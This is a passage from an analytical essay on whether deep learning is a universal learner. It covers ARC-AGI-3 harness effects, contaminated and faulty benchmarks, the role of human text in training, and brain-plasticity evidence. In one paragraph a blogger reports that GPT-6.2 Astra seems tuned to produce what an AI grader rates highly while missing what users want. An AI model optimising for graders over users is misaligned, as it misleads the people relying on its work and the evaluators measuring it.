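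Efficiency also depends on which resource is measured. Astra's run on the standard harness cost $26,098 at its highest setting. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, and estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity.

Cognizant's own experiment shows that a system can score well on ARC-AGI-1 with almost no general ability. Its researchers trained a transformer with 75 million weights, tiny by current standards, on ARC data alone. They built the grids' two-dimensional layout into the model and enlarged the training set with altered copies of the examples. After about four hours on one chip, including the time to generate its answers, the network solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and about 17 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. It can't write a letter or fix a program. Astra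 does well on many tests whose formats differ from ARC's, so the same objection doesn't apply to it.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result a step change but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite endings.

### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize published two sets of scores for Astra on the same day. The weights were the same, and only the harness differed. The standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so earlier work stays available. OpenAI had designed these memory features for its own models.

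| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at full effort. It also corrects a widespread comparison, repeated in TNW's own launch coverage, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness. The new model accounts for the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent on that harness, and the adapter accounts for the remaining rise to 99.9 per cent.

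OpenAI had already made a case for the adapter's features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. With both settings on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Some researchers quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That seems a poor description of the adapter. The adapter ARC Prize describes manages memory, which would be just as useful in any other long task. Human players also remember what they were thinking two moves ago. The adapter is therefore much more general than o1-ioi's selection procedure.

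The standard score is the right one for comparing models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. The adapter score fairly measures what the whole system can do. The difference between the scores means that much of the success depends on a memory that engineers built around the network. This memory is simple and general, so it fits the spirit of Cannell's claim, but gradient descent did not produce it.

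A software vendor's result supports the same conclusion. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Anthropic's Opus 5, which officially scores 30.16 per cent, completed every level in Strands' own harness. The company is advertising its product, and its figure is not an official ARC Prize score. If the claim is right, a good harness can hide a large difference between two models, and the 99.9 per cent is weaker evidence about Astra's weights than it first appears.

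### Contaminated and faulty tests

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering them. A test that marks correct answers as wrong makes the model's score too low.

SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, had both contamination and faulty checks. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. The company also examined 138 of the 500 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of those 138 had checks that rejected correct solutions. These 82 tasks made up about 16 per cent of the whole test, so a model that solved everything correctly might have scored only about 84 per cent. The effects of contamination and faulty checks can partly cancel out, but nobody can tell by how much from a score. OpenAI concluded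 that the test no longer measured progress in coding.

FrontierMath had faults too. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42 per cent. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's summary of the change, scores rose for all models and their ranking stayed similar. This suggests that the errors had mostly caused right answers to be marked wrong. It also means that part of the rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent came from the corrections, although correcting 42 per cent of the problems could not raise scores nearly twentyfold unless models were already solving many of them.

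Contamination was a particular worry because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see (25 per cent) and 11 of the 20 it could not (55 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what would be expected if OpenAI's access explained the score. The earlier GPT-5 Pro showed a similar pattern. Of the eight problems it solved at least once, five were among those Epoch withheld, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

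noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a computer security test of exploiting software flaws, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, so remembering published flaws may not explain the whole drop. Even so, the 100 per cent score was a poor guide to how Astra would do on unpublished flaws.

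Unsolved problems are the best protection against contamination, since no answer exists for a model to remember. AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that the model solved a problem from Epoch's list of open problems from working mathematicians. The problem was about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian, who had contributed it, confirmed the solution, and three other models then solved it. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known question from the 1970s about networks.

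Such results show that models can produce mathematics that is not in their training data. They don't show how often, because developers announce the successes and seldom say how many open problems the model tried. A benchmark has a known number of questions, so it can measure how often a model succeeds, which makes it useful even when its questions are less impressive.

### Tests that are easy to score

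Test designers prefer tasks that a program can mark, and so do developers choosing tasks for reinforcement learning, which needs a reliable reward. Progress is therefore likely to be fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure, and benchmark scores can rise faster than general ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks.

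METR's November 2026 update tested the point directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on skills that matter for AI research, including some that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

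Models have done better on other tests of loosely defined work. OpenAI asked about 100 ChatGPT users to write down everyday tasks, such as planning meals for a parent with diabetes, and to specify what a good answer would contain. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3 per cent, and Astra scored 80 per cent, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. So scores can rise quickly on tasks without a single correct answer. But OpenAI wrote and ran this test itself, and a list of criteria makes a vague task easier to score and to train for.

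A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, illustrates that risk. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes it as able to solve extremely hard problems while often failing to grasp what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, and reports that most user feedback was negative despite strong benchmark results. User feedback is an informal measure, but it comes from people who were trying to get work done.

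### From tests to work

The most detailed figures on real work come from OpenAI's researchers. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without help.

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures put the 50 per cent horizon for OpenAI's research tasks at no more than a few hours. METR's tests put it at about a work week for the best models, more than ten times as long. Estimates of human time are rough in both cases, and real assignments depend on unwritten context that a test designer would spell out. But that context is part of the job, so the gap limits what the benchmark results imply.

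Naam argues from such data that popular forecasts are badly wrong. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. The 80 per cent level matters to employers because an agent that fails half the time needs constant checking. But success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. The benchmarks greatly overstated what agents could do at work, but correctly showed that agents were improving quickly.

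OpenAI's figures also vary with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. All three kinds of work belong to the same profession, but an average would hide differences that a manager needs to know about.

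METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI had sped up research at Anthropic, and Rodriguez summarises the investigation in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that its use of its own AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If so, benchmark gains have carried over into at least one demanding kind of work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. METR also measured the pace largely by the models' test scores, so its estimate covers tasks that are easy to measure and doesn't show whether judgment improved at the same rate.

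## Human knowledge in the training data

Premise 4 is that deep learning's success comes from the simple design and the generic method, not from human knowledge supplied in some other way, such as through the training data. Language models are the hard case for this premise because people wrote nearly everything they learn from in pretraining, and they hold most of the 2026 records in mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games. If their success comes mainly from the human knowledge in that text, the strongest part of the benchmark record is weak evidence for universal learning.

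### What predicting text requires

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argues for pretraining on the grounds that a network learns the easy patterns first, so it needs most of what we call intelligence to reduce its prediction error by the last fractions of a bit per character.

He quotes a comparison that shows how small these fractions may be. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated from people's guesses that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. By 1996 a program using counts of character sequences had reached 1.46 bits. If the top of Shannon's range is right, the program was less than 0.2 bits per character behind people who were using everything they knew about the language and the world.

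Branwen finds a similar pattern in everyday decisions. Almost everyone can pick up a mug without dropping it, and people differ mainly in rare choices, where one mistake among millions of decisions can put somebody in prison. A tiny average improvement can therefore matter a great deal if it comes from getting those rare choices right.

A network might also reduce its errors by memorising, but Branwen uses arithmetic to explain why this stops working. There are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, and a large network could store all their sums. There are 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, several times the number of weights in GPT-3. A method for adding covers every pair, so with enough varied examples it takes less of the network's capacity than storing the sums. The preference for simple functions applies here too, and the varied data make memorising less accurate.

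Branwen was unsure whether any of this would happen in practice. Theorists have described several methods that would solve every problem but need an impossibly large computer, and he saw no obvious reason why text prediction should not be another. The architecture might be unable to form abstractions, or the loss might fall too slowly. For GPT-3 and its smaller relatives, the loss is roughly proportional to C^−0.048, where C is the computation used in training. Using a thousand times as much computation lowers the loss by only 28 per cent, and halving the loss would take almost two million times as much.

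He also admits that nobody could predict which abilities a model would gain at a given loss. Even so, according to Zvi's newsletter *AI #196*, in November 2026 OpenAI published how its pretraining perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, had improved over time, and proposed using it to track the pace of AI development.

Even if Branwen is right, his argument only partly supports premise 4. Nobody wrote an addition procedure into the network's weights, so the learning method deserves credit for finding one. But people had invented the notation, done the sums correctly and published the results. Branwen himself attributes the logic and causality in the data to the people who wrote it.

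### Sutton's objection

In September 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that developers use his bitter lesson to justify enlarging language models. In the transcript, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton replies that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and that they improve as developers add more of it. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as general methods overtook hand-built chess programs, and language models may also reach the limits of the available text.

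He uses "experience" to mean a continuing stream of sensations, actions and rewards. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, which he thinks is different from learning what will happen if it acts. It may make a forecast when asked, but its weights don't change when the forecast turns out to be wrong. It also has no goal in the world outside the text, so the only thing in its training that makes one statement better than another is that a person said it.

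On this reading, language models show that a generic method can absorb what people have already worked out, but they provide much less evidence about whether the method could have worked it out itself. Sutton does not deny premise 2, though. In the same interview, he says he was surprised by how effective neural networks are on language, and that search and learning have "totally won" against systems that rely on hand-coded knowledge.

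He also describes a less visible way that human knowledge enters networks. He says gradient descent solves the problems it is given but does nothing to make a network generalise well, and when networks do generalise, it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. This goes too far, because Mingard and colleagues found that untrained networks already have a bias toward simple functions, although that bias depended on a setting of the kind researchers find by trial and error.

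### Imitation as a starting point

Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience, as they seemed to have done with the models that won gold at the mathematical olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because the consequences of assumptions can be computed, whereas the physical world has to be learned. He agreed that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that it has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that researchers become locked into it.

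Patel developed his reply in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, where he argues that imitation is RL with episodes one token long. The model guesses the next token, and its reward depends on how well it predicted the actual one.

Pretraining on human text is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning (RL) up to a point. Let p be the probability the model gives to the correct token. Suppose we sample a token, give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and apply the standard RL update. The average update is p times the pretraining update, so the two point in the same direction. But if p is one in a thousand, the RL version gets a reward only once in a thousand tries on average, while pretraining uses the correct answer every time. Human text is therefore very efficient training data for a model that knows little. The equivalence also leaves out what Sutton cares about,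 which is that an action changes what happens next. The next word of a finished document is the same whatever the model guesses.

Patel borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels. People could not have gone from water wheels to solar panels and fusion plants without a cheap, plentiful fuel in between. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, uses the same comparison for the opposite purpose. In Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, he calls human data a fossil fuel that provided an amazing shortcut, and he calls systems that learn for themselves a renewable source. Patel and Silver both expect experience to eventually replace human data as the main source of learning, but they disagree about whether the first AGI will have begun with human text.

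Patel thinks nobody could have used RL to train a model from scratch to win olympiad gold or write whole applications, and that the human prior was necessary to start the process. This view is a good defence of premise 5 because it gives today's methods a way past the limits of human data. But accepting it means giving up much of premise 4, because if the human prior was necessary, the generic method did not succeed alone.

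### Games without human examples

DeepMind's Go programs are the best evidence that a deep network can learn without human examples. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of expert players. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2017, started from random weights and trained only by playing against itself.

For each position, the network produces a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to explore about 1,600 continuations, returning most often to the moves that look best. Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, but the search visits them 400, 1,100 and 100 times. Their shares of the visits, 25, 69 and 6 per cent, become the new targets for the network's move probabilities. The final result of the game becomes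 the target for its estimate of the winner. Gradient descent then trains the network on both targets, and the improved network guides a better search.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. That result overstates how much human data held the earlier version back, because DeepMind had also improved the network. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used nearly the same network and algorithm but started from human games and some hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals, so starting from human knowledge did not keep it from superhuman play. The results support Sutton's view that learning without human data ends up stronger, but also Patel's view that imitation is not a dead end.

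AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi and Go, with a separately trained network for each game. DeepMind described these programs as learning from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), pointing out that people had supplied the rules, the convolutional structure and the tree search. He expected other kinds of problems to need different built-in machinery.

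Marcus was right about what DeepMind built in, and the search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. Its network had a rating of 3,055 without the search, slightly below the first AlphaGo's, and 5,185 with it. But the search contains no knowledge of good Go moves, and the same procedure worked for chess. The search is therefore a stronger objection to premise 1, that designers build in little, than to premise 4.

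| System | Human games | Rules of the game | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Used at the start | Built in | Built in |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | None | Built in | Built in |
| MuZero | None | Mostly learned | Built in |

MuZero (2019) addressed part of Marcus's criticism by learning to predict the consequences of its moves, although DeepMind still gave it the legal moves in the current position. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set records on Atari.

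The rules gave these systems a perfect and very fast simulator to practice in, which was more useful than knowledge of strategy. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. A medical student or a company manager has no comparable simulator, and the real world cannot be reset after a mistake.

Patel put to Sutton a question from the philosopher Toby Ord, who observed that MuZero was a general framework for producing specialized agents, since each game needed its own training. Sutton replied that its designers had not been trying to make one agent for all the games, and that nothing in the idea prevents it. But when Patel asked whether RL had ever shown the transfer between tasks that a general agent would need, Sutton said he did not see good transfer anywhere in AI. So far, the broadest systems have learned from human text, and the purest examples of learning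 without human data have been narrow.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a test of how far RL alone can take a language model. It started from a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then gave it problems and an automatic reward for a correct answer in the right format, but no worked solutions to imitate. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its reasoning also became longer, though it was hard to read and mixed languages.

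The method compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more probable. If all the attempts fail, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. A model that succeeds about one time in six produces plenty of successes and failures to compare. A network with random weights would produce random tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000, its chance of writing a particular line of 20 tokens is one in 10^100. RL produced the 55-point gain, but it could only begin because pretraining had already made success fairly common.

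#### Does it add new abilities?

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University questioned whether such training gives a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), they let models make many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time will almost certainly solve it in 256 tries. The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had mostly made the models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

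Lucky guesses complicate this test because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 256 tries about 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and also found the same pattern in programming, where guessing is much less useful. In a reply later in 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted a correct answer only if another language model judged the reasoning behind it to be correct too. On that measure, RL-trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

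In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed every attempt. However, the original had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, so it was not a plain pretrained model.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment with invented operations on strings of letters, so the operations could not have appeared in the model's pretraining text. They taught the model each operation separately, then used RL to reward it for applying two in a row. Afterwards it could combine more than two, but training it to imitate correct answers did not produce this ability. RL can apparently build new skills out of old ones, at least in a setting this simple.

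A further result supports Yue's interpretation for some models. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with random rewards. Its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were accurate. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from abilities the model already had. The effect was weak or absent in several other model families, so it may not explain R1-Zero.

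These experiments suggest that short RL training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, while longer and more varied training can combine them in new ways. The abilities being combined still come from pretraining. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed one more human contribution by having a model invent its own programming problems and a program check the answers by running the code, but they also started with a pretrained model.

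#### New mathematics

Sutton has also argued that imitation rules out discovery. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports that he said in June 2026 that generative AI cannot evaluate its own outputs, so it is incapable of real discovery. Later results are hard to reconcile with this claim. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computation per problem, according to Zvi's *AI #189*. In November, Zvi reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had since cut the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

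These systems can evidently go beyond their sources, but they use concepts, notation and known theorems that mathematicians developed over centuries. In a formal proof, a separate program also does some of the evaluation that Sutton says is missing. He had also told Patel that mathematics was different. A comparable series of discoveries in biology or physics, tested by experiment or observation, would be more direct evidence against his view.

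### The era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 paper by Silver and Sutton, proposes an alternative: agents that learn over months or years from one continuous stream of experience, act in the world as well as in conversation, and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought. Their rewards would come from measurable consequences, such as a person's heart rate or the level of carbon dioxide in the air, instead of from a human judging the agent's plan. Silver and Sutton predict that experience will eventually far outpace the human data behind today's systems, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*.

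Their main example is AlphaProof, which learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated another 100 million through RL. But it began with human proofs, as we would expect from Patel's argument.

Silver and Sutton have both since started companies to pursue the idea. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* says Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build an endlessly learning superintelligence that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reported in September that the company confirmed its new hires but declined to say more. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed launched Oak Lab in July. Nichols's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026)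 says the lab hopes one day to create an agent that runs on 20 watts.

These announcements describe people, money and aims, but no system that has learned broad skills from experience alone. Investors' confidence is weak evidence that one can be built. The most relevant published result came before either company existed. In October 2025, DeepMind researchers including Silver and Junhyuk Oh, who now runs RL at Ineffable, described in *Nature* a system that discovered its own RL rule from the experience of many simulated agents. The rule outperformed hand-designed ones on Atari games and also worked in games that weren't used to discover it. The system replaced some human design with learning, although the agents still practised in simulators that people had built.

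Sutton's own theory limits how much success in a simulator can prove. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast by Sequoia Capital, one of Ineffable's investors, he and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations. AlphaZero never faced that difficulty because its simulator of chess was exact, so its success is weaker evidence for the experience programme than for self-play in games. Sutton also estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and The Decoder quotes his view that current deep learning methods need "fundamentally new ideas". If he is right, replacing the training text with experience would not be enough to save premise 5.

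### A world without people

One way to separate the learning method from the human contribution is to imagine training the same transformer, with the same amount of computation, only on recordings from cameras, microphones and other sensors on a planet with weather, plants and animals but no people. The training method would not need to change, because the next moment of the recording would supply the correct answer, as the next token does in text.

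Weather forecasting suggests that such a network would learn something. Google's MetNet (2020) learned to predict rain over the United States from radar and satellite data, and outperformed a standard physics-based forecast up to seven or eight hours ahead. The rain contains no human knowledge, though people chose the instruments and defined the task. We could reasonably expect the imagined network to predict storms, falling branches and the movements of a herd.

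It is much less clear that a model trained on sensor data would learn to reason. Text contains what people thought worth recording, whereas sensors record everything they detect. A video with a million pixels, 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames per second contains 720 million bits per second before compression, and most of them describe details such as light and leaves. Knowing where a squirrel buried a nut might improve the prediction of only a few frames, weeks later. Branwen worried that the signal for reasoning would be lost among the noise in text, and sensor data would contain far more noise.

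The network might also predict well without finding the laws behind what it records, as did the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits. But it would be unfair to demand that the network invent physics, since a person who grew up alone in such a world probably wouldn't either. Patel made a similar point in the interview when he cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps that people have to learn it from their elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial and error and prediction.

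Sutton would also object that a network of cameras can only record what happens. It would record wet leaves whenever it rains, but a robot could find out what makes the leaves wet by pouring water on them. The experiment should therefore include a version in which the network controls a body and receives rewards.

The most useful comparison would be with a network trained on text. Researchers could give both networks the same small amount of practice on new tasks that involve no language, such as operating unfamiliar machines or playing games with hidden rules. If the network from the empty planet learned as quickly as the other, that would strongly support premise 4, because the generic method would have produced a general ability to learn without human examples. If it could predict its surroundings but learned new tasks slowly, much of the credit for today's systems would belong to the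 people who wrote their training text.

Researchers can run smaller tests sooner. They could remove all worked solutions in one branch of mathematics from the training text, then see whether RL recovers the methods. Premise 4 would also gain support if a single network, starting from random weights, learned many different environments by RL and carried skills from one to another. Researchers did not attempt this with AlphaZero or MuZero.

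A test with old text would be harder to interpret. Arguing Sutton's case, Patel writes that a language model trained on data available in 1900 could not come up with relativity. If one did, it would show that a learner can go well beyond its sources, though it would still have learned the earlier physics from people. A failure would prove little, since nearly every physicist alive in 1900 also failed to come up with relativity.

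## The human brain as a second example of general learning

Deep learning is a single line of engineering, and its success may be partly luck, since the available hardware may have happened to suit it. Luck would be a weaker explanation if a second general learner had developed separately. The human brain is the only known general intelligence, and Cannell thinks it is mostly a generic learner. If he is right, evolution and engineering arrived at similar solutions, and the one evolution found already performs at human level. If most human abilities are innate instead, the brain is evidence against the idea that a general intelligence can start with little built in.

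Deep learning developed partly from research on brains and animals. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) points out that the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks and that research on animal learning inspired reinforcement learning. But nobody copied the brain in detail, so a close match between the brain and deep learning would still be informative.

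Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that brains and artificial networks both adjust enormous numbers of connections until their behaviour fits the world, without discovering the rules behind it. Natural selection fits bodies to environments just as blindly. A cubic millimetre of human cortex has about 300 million adjustable synapses, the connections between neurons. Hasson and colleagues also say that brains and networks differ considerably in wiring, learning rules and objectives, so they are describing a broad family of learning systems.

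### A uniform cortex

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. In the 1950s the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle discovered that its neurons form columns, small circuits that repeat across the sheet. In 1978 he proposed that these circuits do similar work everywhere. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex" (quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*). On this view, a region controls movement or processes sound because of what connects to it.

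In 2004 the technologist Jeff Hawkins popularised a stronger version of this idea, that every region of the cortex runs the same algorithm. The Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle claimed only that the regions do a similar kind of processing. Cannell's theory depends on something close to Hawkins's version, which gets less support from Mountcastle's later review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), because the review allows that columns may vary between large divisions of the cortex in their cells, connections and mode of processing.

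Cell surveys have since found both uniformity and variation. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* compared eight locations in the monkey's cortex. Cell subtypes from one region were generally present in all the others, but in different proportions. The review *Cortical Cartography* reports that in early studies of human tissue, patterns of gene activity differed between areas during development and became more alike with age, except in two areas at opposite ends of the cortex. One of these is the primary visual cortex, the region with the best evidence for general learning.

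These surveys can't show whether there is a common algorithm, because the same cells can form circuits that do different things, and slightly different cells can follow the same learning rule. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* describes two long-standing hypotheses about how cortical areas get their identity. Under the protomap hypothesis, genes fix each area's identity before any signals arrive, while under the protocortex hypothesis, areas acquire their identity from incoming signals. Changing the signals is the direct way to compare the two hypotheses.

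### Rewired ferrets

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets. One day after the ferrets' birth, the researchers cut off the sound signals that normally reach the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the cortex. They also removed one of the usual targets of nerve fibres from the eyes. Some of these fibres grew into the auditory thalamus, which then relayed visual signals to the cortex.

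When the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them striped patterns at various angles. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to stripes at a particular angle, and neurons that respond best to the same angle cluster together. Clusters for successive angles are arranged in a circle around points called pinwheels. The rewired auditory cortex also had clusters and pinwheels, and its neurons were as selective as those in a normal visual cortex. However, its clusters were larger, and it had only 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with the normal 4.5.

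A companion experiment tested whether the ferrets could see with this cortex. The researchers trained them to respond differently to lights and sounds, then showed them a light where only the rewired pathway could detect it. The ferrets responded as they did to other lights, although their vision through this pathway was less sharp. Mriganka Sur, who led the research, told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization" than the visual cortex.

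In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell suggests that crude surgery may explain the shortfall. The input may also explain some of it. Sharma and colleagues note that most of the rerouted signals came from a different type of retinal cell than the ones that supply the visual cortex. Or the auditory cortex may have innate wiring that suits sound better than sight. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that much of what makes cortex visual comes from its input. Sight and hearing both involve finding patterns in signals from a sense organ, though, so the result is weaker evidence that the same tissue could learn to plan or reason.

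### Echolocation and the case against reorganisation

Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In 2011 Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned the brains of two blind men skilled at this while playing them recordings of clicks with the echoes and matching recordings without them. The echoes changed activity in the men's visual cortex but made no detectable difference in their auditory cortex. Cannell considers this important because echolocation requires fast coordination between hearing and movement, and evolution can hardly have prepared the visual cortex for it.

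Activity alone does not show that a brain region is doing useful work. In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues found better evidence by testing a different skill, reading Braille. People who had been blind from an early age made more mistakes when magnetic pulses disrupted their visual cortex.

The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute the usual interpretation of such findings in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). They accept that brains change after blindness or amputation, but deny that any part of the cortex takes on a new function. They think training and injury strengthen connections and abilities that were already there.

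Part of their argument is about how researchers map the brain. Suppose a patch of cortex responds with a strength of 10 to the index finger and 4 to the middle finger. If researchers label each patch by its strongest input, they will label this one "index finger". If the person loses the index finger, they will relabel the patch "middle finger", and the middle finger will seem to have taken it over. But the patch still responds to the middle finger with a strength of 4.

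One of Thaler's two echolocators went blind at 14, after his visual cortex had processed years of visual input. This fits Makin and Krakauer's account well, since auditory connections to the visual cortex probably existed before he lost his sight. The ferrets are harder to explain this way, because the surgery created a pathway that normal ferrets lack. Makin and Krakauer can still say that the auditory cortex could already process such input.

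That reply supports much of Cannell's argument, because if a region that evolved for hearing can already compute what vision requires, the computation is fairly general. The main disagreement is about what limits each region. Makin and Krakauer think an inherited blueprint restricts what a region can ever do, even early in life, whereas a universal learner would be restricted mainly by its input and size. Evidence from two or three senses doesn't show which view is right about the rest of the cortex.

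### Recurring regions and lasting damage

Neuroscientists have long found the same specialised regions in nearly the same places in every human brain, and Cannell concedes that this seems to favour the rival theory, evolved modularity.

Reading shows that a brain region can appear in much the same place across people without being an innate module. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a reading module, yet the region that responds to written words is in much the same place in literate people, whichever script they read. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at age 5, before they could read, and again at 8. The connections of each child's visual cortex at 5 predicted where the word region would appear. Genes may therefore determine where a learned skill develops by laying down the brain's long-distance connections.

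Faces are a more contested case. Zador cites evidence that monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them at first sight. In 2017, however, Michael Arcaro and colleagues found that monkeys raised this way did not develop the usual face regions in the brain, and tended to look at hands instead of faces. An innate preference could still help start the learning, but this evidence suggests that the specialised regions need experience of faces to develop.

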